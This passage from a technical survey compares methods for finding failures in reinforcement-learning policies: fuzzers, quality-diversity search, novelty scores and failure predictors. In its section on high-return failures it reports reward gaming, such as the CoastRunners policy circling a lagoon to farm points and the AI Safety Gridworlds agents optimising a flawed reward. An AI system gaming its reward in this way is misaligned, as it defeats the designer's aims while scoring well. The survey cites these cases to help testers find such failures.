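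A tester who applies the oracle while collecting seeds will usually find a failure before the search begins, so the search may be unnecessary. At a failure rate of 0.056%, 2,000 random scenarios have about a 67% chance of including at least one failure. At Cart Pole's rate of 0.226%, the chance is about 99%.

The return still guides the search in Mountain Car. CureFuzz, the related tool that also rewards novelty, started with 2,000 seeds too but needed 1,502 tests, so the large pool alone doesn't explain why MDPFuzz needed 96. A tester who wants many failures can also spread the effort of preparing the seeds over all those failures. Kang and colleagues found slightly more Mountain Car failures with MDPFuzz than with random testing over 12 hours.

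The quality-diversity search provides better evidence because its test count includes the preparation. To find a first failure in Mountain Car, it needs 656 tests, 70% fewer than random testing, a gap of about three standard errors. In Cart Pole it needs more than three times as many tests as random testing, and in the other two tasks there is no clear difference. So the return speeds up this search in only one of the four tasks, and in that task the return and the failure condition measure the same thing.

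### Failures that earn high returns

So far, every failure has earned a low return. This need not be so, as the stop-sign example showed.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also illustrate the difference between functional faults and reward faults with a car on a highway. At every time step, the car earns 1 point if it is driving faster than 60 miles per hour and loses 1 point if it is slower. The episode ends after 10 seconds or when the car collides with something. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the simulator takes 20 steps per second:

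| Episode | Return | Functional fault | Reward fault at a threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph for the full 10 seconds | 200 | No | No |
| 70 mph, then a collision after 8 seconds | 160 | Yes | No |
| 70 mph for 7 seconds, then 50 mph for 3 | 80 | No | Yes |
| 25 mph for the full 10 seconds | −200 | No | Yes |

The collision has the second-highest return. A search for low returns would keep scenarios in which the car drives slowly, perhaps because of heavy traffic, and these may have little in common with scenarios in which it crashes at speed.

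Adding a penalty for collisions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With a penalty of 50 points, the episode with the collision would still earn 110, more than either of the slower but safe episodes. The penalty would have to exceed 80 points for the collision episode to score below the one where the car slowed to 50 miles per hour, and 360 points for it to score below the one where the car drove at 25. Zolfagharian and colleagues also note that an episode with a functional fault can have an acceptable return even when the reward penalizes unsafe actions.

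*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The policy found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy scored about 20% more on average than human players. If failure means not finishing the race, these failed runs scored higher than a normal race would.

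A tester who watched one episode would notice this failure, because the policy routinely behaves this way, but it is hard to recognise from the score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Judged by that score, the policy would have looked better than a human player. Searching for low returns would have made matters worse by directing the tester to episodes in which the boat circled less successfully.

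DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, in which the designer gives the policy extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are potential-based. Roughly, this means that each extra reward equals the change in some measure of progress, so going in a circle earns nothing overall. Rewards for targets that reappear don't meet this condition. A tester who can see the reward formula should therefore check whether the policy could collect any reward repeatedly, or collect rewards faster by breaking a requirement.

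*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests policies in small grid environments that have a visible reward, which the policy learns from, and a separate performance function, which measures what the designer wants. Policies trained with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn the visible reward quite well. In the environments designed to have a faulty reward, they did poorly on the performance function. In those designed to test robustness, they had trouble earning the maximum return. A tester could therefore detect the robustness problems from the return, but would need the performance function to detect the problems caused by a faulty reward.

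A theorem also limits how far return can stand in for safety. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if a policy can never do better on one by doing worse on the other. The paper proves that, if every stochastic policy is possible, a pair is unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank all policies alike. So if one function is the training reward and the other is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, there will usually be some policy that earns more than another and also fails more often. The theorem compares policies, whereas a tester compares scenarios for one policy, so near-failures may still score low in a given task. But retraining a policy to a higher average return doesn't guarantee that it will fail less often. The result is less strict if only a finite set of policies is possible, since other unhackable pairs then always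 exist.

If a policy might earn more reward by breaking a requirement, the tester should apply the oracle to every episode and also look at some of the episodes with the highest returns. In CoastRunners, for example, the policy scored well above human players, which was itself a reason to watch the boat.

### Return thresholds as failure oracles

Some tools also use the return as the failure oracle. One is AgentFuzz, a fuzzing tool for reinforcement learning systems (Li, Wan and Özbek, 2022). According to Kang and colleagues, it generates varied starting states, adds up the reward in each episode and labels the episode as failed if the total is below a preset threshold. In the notation used earlier, F(x) = 1 whenever G(x) is less than the threshold.

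If an oracle counts an episode as a failure only when its return is low, failures score low by definition. Episodes in which the policy runs stop signs wouldn't count as failures unless their returns were also low. An experiment with this oracle therefore can't provide evidence that low returns indicate crashes. If a reward-guided search finds more failures than random testing, the result shows only that the search finds more low-return episodes.

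Defining failure as a return below a threshold almost guarantees that near-failures score low too, provided the return changes gradually from one scenario to the next. If the threshold is 100, a scenario just outside the failing region will have a return slightly above 100. Cart Pole is an exception because its return drops suddenly. A threshold just below 500 would identify exactly the same failures as the limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position, but every passing run would earn 500. So even with a threshold oracle, the tester has to check that the passing returns vary.

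The number of failures also depends on where the tester sets the threshold. In Mountain Car, the tester might count as failures only the cars that haven't reached the goal by step 200, or also those that reach it after step 150. The policy behaves the same in both cases, but the second failure rate is equal or higher. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the returns can produce almost any failure rate.

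A threshold is still a reasonable oracle if the tester wants to avoid low return itself. A delivery robot that always arrives an hour late is of little use, even if it drives safely. It is then best to report reward faults and functional faults separately, as the highway table does, because a single total of 50 failures could mean 50 collisions or 50 late arrivals.

### A pilot check before the search

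The tester can check whether near-failures score low by mutating passing scenarios with low returns as often as other passing scenarios, then comparing how often the mutants fail. The mutation counts have to match because the search mutates some scenarios more than others, and those would produce more failures simply because they were tested more.

1. Run random scenarios until the policy has passed 1,000 of them.
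2. Look at the returns of those passes. If they are all the same, as in Cart Pole, stop and use another method.
3. Put the 100 passes with the lowest returns in one group. Draw 100 of the other 900 at random to form a comparison group.
4. Mutate each of these 200 parents 10 times, using the mutation size and validity check intended for the search.
5. Run the 2,000 mutants, apply the failure oracle, and record which parent each failure came from.

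Suppose 24 of the 1,000 mutants in the low-return group fail, compared with 6 of the 1,000 in the comparison group. The low-return parents seem to produce failures four times as often. But mutants of the same parent resemble each other, so one parent very close to a failure could produce ten failures by itself. Counting the parents that have at least one failing mutant is safer. If there are 15 such parents in the low-return group and 5 in the comparison group, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.2. This is fairly good evidence that the return helps find failures.

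Other results would lead to different decisions:

| Low-return parents with a failing mutant | Other parents with a failing mutant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Use the return to guide the search |
| 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Use random testing or look for another signal |
| 1 of 100 | 8 of 100 | Don't search for low returns, which lead away from failures |

The last row shows what a tester might see in a task like Lunar Lander, where the policy earns low returns in a region it handles safely.

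The pilot takes about 3,000 runs, but most of them remain useful. The 1,000 passes can serve as the seed pool for a later search, and each failing mutant is a failure the tester wanted to find. The pilot still takes a long time in a slow simulator. At 18 seconds a run, as in Kang and colleagues' CARLA experiments, it takes 15 hours, which is longer than the 12-hour search it might be used to plan.

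Rare failures cause a bigger problem. If the policy fails in 0.1% of random scenarios, 1,000 mutants of ordinary passes may produce about one failure. Even if mutants of low-return parents produce four times as many, a difference of four failures to one could easily be chance. With 5,000 mutants in each group, the expected counts would be 20 and 5, but the pilot would then take over 10,000 runs, while random testing finds its first failure after 1,000 on average. For a policy this good, it makes more sense to split the budget between guided search and random testing from the start, then move more of it to whichever finds more failures per run.

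The choice of groups should match how the search uses the return. The pilot above tests whether low-return scenarios make good parents. MDPFuzz instead picks parents by sensitivity, so a tester who plans to use it should also compare the 100 most sensitive passes with 100 others. Estimating sensitivity takes one extra run for each of the 1,000 passes. The two comparisons may give different results because a scenario can have a low return that hardly changes under mutation.

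The result holds only for the mutation size and policy used in the pilot. If low returns extend only a short distance around each failure, small mutations may find failures that large ones miss. The tester should repeat the pilot after any substantial retraining, because the policy will have changed.

It also helps to compare the failures each group found. All 15 productive parents in the low-return group might lie next to the same failure, in which case the return has led to one discovery, not 15. The 5 productive parents in the comparison group might have led to a different kind of failure. For example, if the low-return group produced only falls on steep ground and the comparison group produced falls at hurdles, a search guided by return alone would probably miss the falls at hurdles, so part of the budget should go to random scenarios.

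## Combine reward with novelty or diversity

A search guided by the return can get stuck in one low-reward region and keep finding variants of the same failure. *DiCriTest*, which presents a newer scenario generator, likewise describes existing methods as often getting stuck in cycles of very similar tests.

MDPFuzz's novelty test is one remedy. Pang and colleagues found that the test helped the search cover more of the space of state sequences on ACAS Xu, but it is slow and affects only which mutants stay in the pool. Later tools measure novelty with less computation or build diversity into the search itself.

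### CureFuzz: novelty as a prediction error

In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He and colleagues replace MDPFuzz's density estimate with two small neural networks of the same shape. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output for a given state is arbitrary but fixed. CureFuzz trains the other network, the predictor, to reproduce that output for every state the policy passes through. If the training has included many similar states, the predictor comes close. If it has included few, the predictor can only guess at an arbitrary number, and its error is large:

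novelty of state s = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

T(s) and P(s) are the outputs of the target and the predictor. The novelty of a scenario is the average novelty of all the states in its episode. The idea comes from random network distillation, a method that encourages reinforcement learning agents to explore during training.

CureFuzz then gives each seed an energy, and picks seeds with a probability proportional to it:

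energy = exp(−αr) + exp(βi) + γm

Here r is the seed's return and i is its novelty. CureFuzz computes m by running the policy from the seed and from a slightly perturbed copy, then measuring the distance between the two final states. He and colleagues call m robustness, although it is largest where the policy is least robust. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term.

MDPFuzz's sensitivity depends on how much the return changes, whereas m depends on where the episode ends. This helps when the return is uninformative. In Cart Pole, for example, every passing episode has a return of 500, but i and m can still differ between passing seeds.

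A passing mutant joins the pool if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if its return is lower than its parent's. As in MDPFuzz, failures go on a separate list and the search does not mutate them.

The paper doesn't report the values of the three constants. Lin and colleagues looked for them in the released code and found that its settings differ from the paper's formulas. They followed the code, scaled returns to between 0 and 1, and used α = 5, β = 0.01 and γ = 1. Without the scaling, a Mountain Car return of −150 would make the first term e⁷⁵⁰, which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

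The constants also decide whether novelty has any influence on which seed the search picks. The next table applies those values to the published formula, for three invented seeds:

| Seed | Scaled return | Novelty | m | Energy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low return | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.368 + 1.005 + 0.1 = 1.473 | 29% |
| Novel | 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.011 + 1.051 + 0.1 = 1.162 | 23% |
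| Unstable | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.011 + 1.005 + 1.4 = 2.416 | 48% |

The second seed is ten times as novel as the others but is the least likely to be selected. With β = 1 instead of 0.01, its novelty term would be e⁵, or about 148, and the search would pick it 97% of the time. Depending on β, a version of CureFuzz rebuilt from the paper could therefore select seeds almost entirely by novelty or hardly use it at all. Printing the three terms for a few hundred seeds can reveal such an imbalance before a long run.

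He and colleagues tested the same five models as Pang and colleagues, mostly with the same two hours of sampling and 12 hours of search. They repeated each experiment five times and compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz, with G-Model (described below), and with a version of CureFuzz that had no novelty component. These are the average numbers of failures:

| Model under test | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
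|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

Without its novelty component, CureFuzz finds 44% to 84% fewer failures, which is strong evidence that the component matters in this program. In BipedalWalker, though, the version without it still finds nearly three times as many failures as MDPFuzz, so something else in the design must also help there.

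The experiment doesn't measure how much the return contributes, because every version of CureFuzz it tests uses the return. It also doesn't include random testing, so the table can't show that any of these tools beats chance. Kang and colleagues did include random testing in their later benchmark, where CureFuzz fared much worse. The Coop Navi row needs extra caution because He and colleagues ran the official release of MDPFuzz before the replication study reported the bug in its seed pool, and the bug presumably affected their count for MDPFuzz.

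### Quality-diversity testing: the lowest return in each cell

CureFuzz adds return and novelty, so a very low return can make up for a lack of novelty. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing returns only between scenarios in which the policy behaves similarly. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) adapts quality-diversity search to policy testing.

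The tester first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise how the policy acted in an episode. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues use the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touches the ground. They divide each number's range into 50 parts, giving a grid of 2,500 cells. Their main algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps only the scenario with the lowest return so far in each cell. It starts by adding random scenarios to the grid, then repeatedly picks a stored scenario, mutates it, runs the policy on it, and finds the result's cell.

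To see one round of updates, suppose positions run from −1 to 1 and velocities from −1 to 0, so that a cell is 0.04 wide and 0.02 high. The numbers are invented. The search picks scenario A, an initial push on the spacecraft after which it touches down at position 0.13 with velocity −0.31 and earns a return of 210. Its column is (0.13 + 1) / 0.04 = 28.25, rounded down to 28, and its row is (−0.31 + 1) / 0.02 = 34.5, rounded down to 34. The search then tries four mutants of A in turn:

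| Mutant | Position, velocity at touchdown | Cell | Return | Return stored in that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.22, −0.47 | 30, 26 | 140 | 165 | Replaces the stored scenario |
| C | 0.15, −0.31 | 28, 34 | 225 | 210 (A) | Dropped |
| D | 0.66, −0.75 | 41, 12 | 230 | None | Stored |
| E | 0.23, −0.47 | 30, 26 | −80, crashes | 140 (B) | Replaces B |

D has a higher return than its parent, so a search that only accepted lower returns would have dropped it. MAP-Elites stores D because no earlier episode touched down in that way, and later mutants of D may reveal a failure unrelated to A. The cell with the lowest return can't dominate the search, because it holds only one scenario however many of its mutants score low.

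E stays in the grid although it is a failure, so the search can still mutate it. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz never mutate failures. Mazouni and colleagues describe retrieving the failures from the grid after the search, but if a slow, clumsy run that passes later lands in E's cell with a return of −90, it will replace E. Failures with high returns, like the fast collision in the highway example, are the most likely to be lost this way. The tester should therefore log every failure when it happens and use the grid only to guide the search.

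Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests, repeated everything with 10 random seeds, and did include random testing. They also ran Novelty Search, which looks for behaviours far from those already seen and ignores the return altogether. Besides Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker, they used Taxi, in which a policy picks up a passenger on an 18-by-13 map and drives to a destination. The table gives the number of failures relative to random testing at the end of the budget, with the largest gain reported for Lunar Lander:

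| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | About equal |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites is the only one of the three algorithms that beats random testing in every environment. The return may not be the reason, because Novelty Search doesn't use it and still does better than MAP-Elites in BipedalWalker and nearly as well in Lunar Lander. Using the return seems to improve reliability more than it increases the number of failures found, since Novelty Search varied far more between repetitions. Even this is uncertain, because the two algorithms also differ in how they store scenarios and choose parents.

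The Lunar Lander result seems to conflict with that of Lin and colleagues, whose quality-diversity search needed about as many tests as random testing to find a first failure in that environment. The policies differ, but a likely explanation is that MAP-Elites mutates the failures it has stored. After finding one failure, it can produce many more from the same region, which raises the total number of failures without making the first easier to find.

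### What the descriptor counts as different

The descriptor determines which failures the search treats as different. In Lunar Lander, if the descriptor is touchdown position and speed, two landings with the same values fall into the same cell, even if one spacecraft then tips over and the other slides off the pad. The search also counts landings far apart as different failures when both spacecraft end up hitting the same ridge.

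In the experiment, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did in Lunar Lander, but the final states of its failed episodes were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the policy first touched the ground at varied positions and then, while moving towards the pad, kept colliding with the same edge of the terrain. The number of distinct failures found would then depend on whether the tester cares about the touchdown or the collision.

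The BipedalWalker experiments compared four pairs of descriptors built from measurements such as the angle of the body, the force on the joints and how often both feet left the ground. The advantage of MAP-Elites over random testing ranged from 11.5% to 30%. Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more, which makes sense because it relies only on behaviour.

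The size of the cells also matters. If a single cell covers every behaviour, MAP-Elites becomes a search for the lowest return. If the cells are so small that hardly any two episodes share one, scenarios rarely compete and the return has little influence on the search. With 5,000 tests and 2,500 cells, each cell would get only two tests on average.

Choosing good descriptors takes knowledge of the task. For example, He and colleagues left another grid-based tool, DeepHyperion, out of their comparison because they had neither ready-made features nor the expertise to design them. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues reduce this problem in a later journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. They run scenarios several times with different chance events and use the results to define a behaviour space that works for any task. They report more diverse failures than a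 leading policy-testing tool "without significantly reducing fault discovery", a more modest claim than the large gains in the table above.

### SeqDivFuzz: stop familiar episodes early

CureFuzz and MAP-Elites identify repetitive tests only after running them. SeqDivFuzz, a 2023 tool by Wang and colleagues, aims to identify them during the episode. According to Kang and colleagues, it compares the states so far with a sample of reference sequences, called golden sequences. A Siamese network passes both sequences through the same weights, and the distance between the two outputs measures how much the sequences differ. Under a voting rule, the tool then stops the episode if it is too similar to earlier ones and moves to another seed. The tool relies mainly on state coverage for guidance and much less on the return.

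If the tool stops a share u of all episodes after a fraction v of their length, the average episode takes 1 − u × (1 − v) of the time of a full one. Stopping 60% of episodes a third of the way through reduces the average to 0.6, so the tester can run 1.67 times as many tests in the same time. But an episode that starts out familiar can still end in a failure, which the tester will miss if the tool stops the episode early. In this example, early stopping finds more failures overall only if the stopped episodes would have contained less than 40% of all failures. The time spent on comparisons lowers that limit.

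The risk of stopping an episode that would have failed depends on whether the policy's behavior changes before the failure. Comparison with earlier episodes can detect a car drifting slowly out of its lane, but a walking robot may move exactly as it did in a hundred earlier episodes until it catches its foot on step 250. Testers can estimate the risk by letting a random tenth of the episodes they would have stopped run to the end and counting how many fail.

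### G-Model: novelty without reward

*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates test scenarios with a diffusion model, using neither mutation nor the return. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise step by step. According to Kang and colleagues, who call the method G-Model, it first trains the generator on normal cases, then fine-tunes it to favour scenarios whose episodes end in an unfamiliar state.

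The generator imitates scenarios that make sense, so its output should be valid more often than a random change to 66 numbers would be. Its weakness is that it considers only the final state, so two cars that stop at the same spot count as the same outcome, even if one ran a red light on the way. CureFuzz averages novelty over the whole episode, so it would detect the difference.

Li and colleagues evaluated the framework on five benchmarks, including autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and report that it found more diverse failures than the leading tools of the time. In He and colleagues' experiments, G-Model found more failures than MDPFuzz on four of the five models, the exception being ACAS Xu. A method that does not use the return can therefore compete with one that depends on it. However, the comparison did not include random testing, so both methods may have done well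 largely because the failures were easy to find.

### Different scenarios or different failures

Failures can differ in the scenarios that cause them or in what the policy does when it fails. Kang and colleagues measure both kinds of diversity. For input diversity, they cluster similar failing scenarios and count the clusters. For output diversity, they do the same with the sequences of states in the failed episodes.

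Diverse scenarios do not guarantee diverse behaviour, or vice versa. Changing the weather and moving a car parked three streets away produces a very different CARLA scenario, but the policy may still hit the same lorry for the same reason. Two almost identical starts can also lead to unrelated mistakes. Kang and colleagues examined individual BipedalWalker failures and found one cluster of robots that became unsteady at low speed and fell forwards, and another of robots that leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. In the same task, SeqDivFuzz's failures formed eight clusters of scenarios but only two of behaviour, while the quality-diversity search's failures formed two clusters of scenarios and about 16 of behaviour.

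Testers need diverse inputs to find out in which conditions a vehicle is unsafe, and diverse behaviour to find out what the policy has failed to learn. Diverse behaviour may also make the failures more useful for retraining.

Any count of distinct failures depends on how finely the tester groups them. He et al. laid a grid over the state space and counted the cells that contained a failure. For the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz reached 10 cells and MDPFuzz nine when each dimension was cut into five segments. With 100 segments, the same runs gave 89 cells for CureFuzz, about three times MDPFuzz's 30.

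A fine grid can also make similar failures look distinct. In Coop Navi, most of G-Model's failures lay near the edge of the permitted area, but when the grid used 100 segments, the 185 failures occupied about 185 cells, so almost every one counted as a new type. In BipedalWalker, He and colleagues treated every failing sequence of ground types as distinct, which made all 658 of CureFuzz's failures different by definition. Reporting counts at several resolutions and watching a few episodes from each group is safer.

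### When the extra computation pays

Computing novelty takes time that a tester could spend on more runs. If one simulation takes t seconds and the method adds c seconds of computation to each test, the method must find 1 + c/t times as many failures per test as random testing to find the same number in the same total time.

He and colleagues measured c for both fuzzers. CureFuzz took 0.011 seconds per test in BipedalWalker and 0.008 in CARLA, with the policy trained by reinforcement learning. MDPFuzz, with its density estimate, took 0.970 and 0.855. Random testing in Kang and colleagues' benchmark gives values for t of about 0.1 seconds in BipedalWalker and 18 seconds in CARLA. The two groups used different computers, so the results are rough:

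| Method | Failures per test needed in BipedalWalker | Failures per test needed in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| CureFuzz | 1.11 times random testing | 1.0004 times |
| MDPFuzz with its novelty test | 11 times | 1.05 times |

In CARLA, even a slight improvement in the choice of scenarios therefore repays the computation.

The number of tests each tool completed in the same benchmark follows this pattern. All tools had 12 hours, and the table gives their tests as a share of those that random testing ran:

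| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CureFuzz | 14% | 20% | 93% |
| Quality-diversity search | 72% | 30% | 92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 14% | 2% | 87% |
| G-Model | 39% | 23% | 100% |

Computation doesn't explain all of the gap in the two fast tasks. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also ran out of seeds, within four hours in Mountain Car and within eight in BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues attribute this to strict rules for discarding seeds. CureFuzz's published algorithm has no step for discarding seeds, so the released program may differ from the paper here too.

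CureFuzz needs a second run to calculate m for a seed. In a slow simulator, where a run takes 18 seconds, this adds far more time than the two networks do. Reusing the episodes can make up for part of that time. *Learning from the Test* (2026), which uses CureFuzz for its safety tests, saves every episode from the search as training data for new policies.

With a fast simulator, it is often simpler to run many random tests and group the failures afterwards. When a run takes many seconds, finding the same collision 100 times takes too long, and it is worth trying a grid of behaviours or a novelty score that is quick to compute. The choice can also depend on how much time people spend on the results. If an engineer needs half an hour to diagnose each failure, 100 copies of one collision take 50 hours, however quickly the simulator produced them.

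## Train a failure predictor when reward gives too little guidance

Novelty spreads a search over more scenarios but doesn't guide it towards failures. Lin and colleagues found that every passing episode in Cart Pole earns the same return, so the return doesn't guide the search there either. A tester can instead train a failure predictor, a model that takes a scenario x and returns f(x), the estimated chance that the policy fails there. The model learns from past episodes that the failure oracle has labelled as passes or failures. The search then looks for scenarios with a high f(x) and runs the policy only on those.

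A predictor learns to predict whatever the oracle counts as a failure, so it can also flag failures that earn a high return, as in the stop-sign example. It scores a scenario in milliseconds, whereas running one may take many seconds. However, the predictor needs examples of failure to train on, and a good policy produces very few.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Collecting 100 failures from the median humanoid policy that Uesato and colleagues tested would take 11 million episodes, so they use the training log instead. The log already contains episodes from earlier versions of the policy, which failed far more often. For each episode, it records the scenario x, the outcome and θ, which represents how far training had progressed and how much randomness the policy was using to explore. A neural network learns to predict the chance of failure from x and θ.

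A simplified case explains why this can work. Suppose the true chance of failure is a product:

chance of failure = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is how hard the scenario is and h(θ) is how prone that version of the policy is to fail. If an early version fails in 1% of episodes and the final one in 0.001%, then 10,000 episodes of the early version give about 100 failures to learn g from. The final version would need 10 million episodes to give as many. The network will estimate h poorly for the final version, but this does no harm in a search because the error multiplies every scenario's score by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

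Uesato and colleagues state that the method is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. Suppose a driving policy hits walls early in training, then learns to avoid them but later starts taking bends so fast that it skids on wet roads. The log would contain many wall collisions and hardly any skids, so a tester using the predictor would test narrow roads instead of wet ones.

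Uesato and colleagues draw n scenarios at random and run the policy only on the one with the highest f(x). If the policy passes, they draw n new scenarios. Repeatedly running the scenario with the highest f(x) out of all possible scenarios would be the fastest way to find a failure if the predictor were perfect. But an imperfect network may have overestimated the chance of failure in that scenario, and the tester would keep running it anyway.

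Picking the scenario that the predictor rates most likely to fail out of n can raise the failure rate by at most a factor of n, because even a perfect predictor can't find a failure among n scenarios that the policy handles safely. At one failure in 110,000 episodes, picking from 100 scenarios at a time would take at least 1,100 tests on average to find one failure. For rare failures, the tester has to score thousands of scenarios for each one the simulator runs.

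Uesato and colleagues tried the method on the humanoid and on TORCS, a racing simulator in which the shape of the track varies and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The table shows the effort needed to find one failure, as a median over five policies for each task. The last column includes the time needed to train the predictor.

| Task | Episodes, random testing | Episodes, predictor | Time, random testing | Time, predictor |
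|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The reported median reduction in episodes is 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reductions in time are smaller, at 27-fold and 61-fold, mostly because of training. A tester who wants many failures needs to do the training only once, and each further humanoid failure takes about six minutes to find.

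They also tried a simpler method, which re-runs the scenarios that failed during training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, a large improvement on random testing for almost no work. But one of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all the scenarios it had failed in training, and still failed in others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old scenarios could occur under the test distribution, and none of them produced a failure.

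### Estimating the failure rate with a predictor

Although a guided search favours hard scenarios, a tester with a predictor can still use it to estimate the failure rate:

1. Draw a scenario at random and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw again.
2. Run the policy on the scenario, and count any failure as 1/√f(x) failures.
3. Divide the total by the number of tests, then multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large number of random scenarios, which the tester only needs to score.

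Suppose 1% of scenarios are hard, with a failure probability of 0.04, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.0001. The true failure rate is then about 0.05%. If the predictor is accurate, the tester keeps hard scenarios with probability 0.2 and easy ones with probability 0.01, so hard scenarios make up about 17% of the tests. The tester can expect nearly seven failures in 1,000 of these tests, compared with about 0.5 in 1,000 random tests. The tester gives failures in hard scenarios less weight than failures in easy ones, so the estimate still averages about 0.05%.

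Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. In driving, their method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000.

The estimate is correct on average as long as f(x) is never zero, but it can be far off in a single experiment. If the predictor gives a dangerous scenario a score of 0.000001, the tester keeps it only once in 1,000 draws and will probably report a failure rate that is too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing in parallel and using the estimate from random testing if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

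### STARLA: predicted failure alongside the return

STARLA, a tool by Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches for functional faults using both a failure predictor and the return. The predictor evaluates whole episodes rather than starting scenarios.

An episode can pass through hundreds of slightly different states, so STARLA first groups similar states. It compares them using the policy's own value estimates, Q(s, a), which are the returns the policy's network predicts after action a in state s. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, Q(s, a)/d rounds up to the same integer in both states. With d = 1, a state with estimates of 41.2 and 38.7 for two actions shares a group with one whose estimates are 41.9 and 38.1, because both pairs round up to 42 and 39. A larger d gives fewer, coarser groups.

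The predictor is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Its input is a list of ones and zeros showing which groups the episode visited. For Cart Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues collected 1,500 episodes from the finished policy and 611 from its training, favouring later training episodes because they better resemble the final policy's behaviour. They fitted the forest to 70% of these episodes and tested it on the rest.

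The forest had 97% precision (the share of predicted failures that are real) and 97% recall (the share of real failures that it predicts). Both were 99% in Mountain Car. But this is an easier problem than predicting failure from the start, because the forest's input includes the states just before the cart leaves the track.

The search evolves a population of episodes with a genetic algorithm. It cuts two episodes at states from the same group and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It also mutates episodes by changing a state in the middle, such as the angle of the pole, and running the policy from there. Three scores guide the selection:

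- a low return;
- a high predicted chance of failure;
- low certainty, measured as the average gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the next most likely one.

The search keeps the best episodes on each score separately, so it can keep a fast but dangerous drive because of its high predicted chance of failure, even if its return is high.

Joined episodes may be impossible, so Zolfagharian and colleagues run the final candidates. If the policy chooses a different action from the stored one, they replace the state it observes with the stored state, and they discard the episode if the action still differs. Some of STARLA's failures therefore depend on changing what the policy observes mid-episode. They defend the replacements by arguing that the two states are very similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of cases in Cart Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. This standard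 is loose because it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two state vectors and doesn't account for their length. Two states have a distance of zero even if every number in one is double the corresponding number in the other.

The next table compares STARLA with random testing for the same number of executed episodes. That number either includes the random episodes that form STARLA's first population or excludes them, as might be reasonable if a supplier provided them.

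| Task | First population | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart Pole | Included | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Included | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four gains are statistically significant, but these policies fail in about 33% and 13% of random episodes, so the results are weak evidence about policies that rarely fail. Zolfagharian and colleagues count a Cart Pole failure when the cart leaves the track, and a Mountain Car failure when the car crosses the left edge, which the standard rewards do little to prevent. They acknowledge that random testing may find more failures in a fast simulator.

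The experiments don't show how much the return contributed, because they compare only the complete search with random testing. The return probably helped in both tasks, since a cart that leaves the track stops earning points and a car that crosses the left edge gets the lowest reward. To separate the return's effect from the predictor's, a tester would have to repeat the search once without the return as a score and once without the predictor.

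### Indago: searching the predictor instead of the simulator

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, go back to predicting failure from the scenario alone. Their tool, Indago, trains a small neural network on the scenarios and outcomes in the training log. It then changes a scenario step by step until the network predicts a high chance of failure, instead of picking the best of many random scenarios. It runs the policy only after this search.

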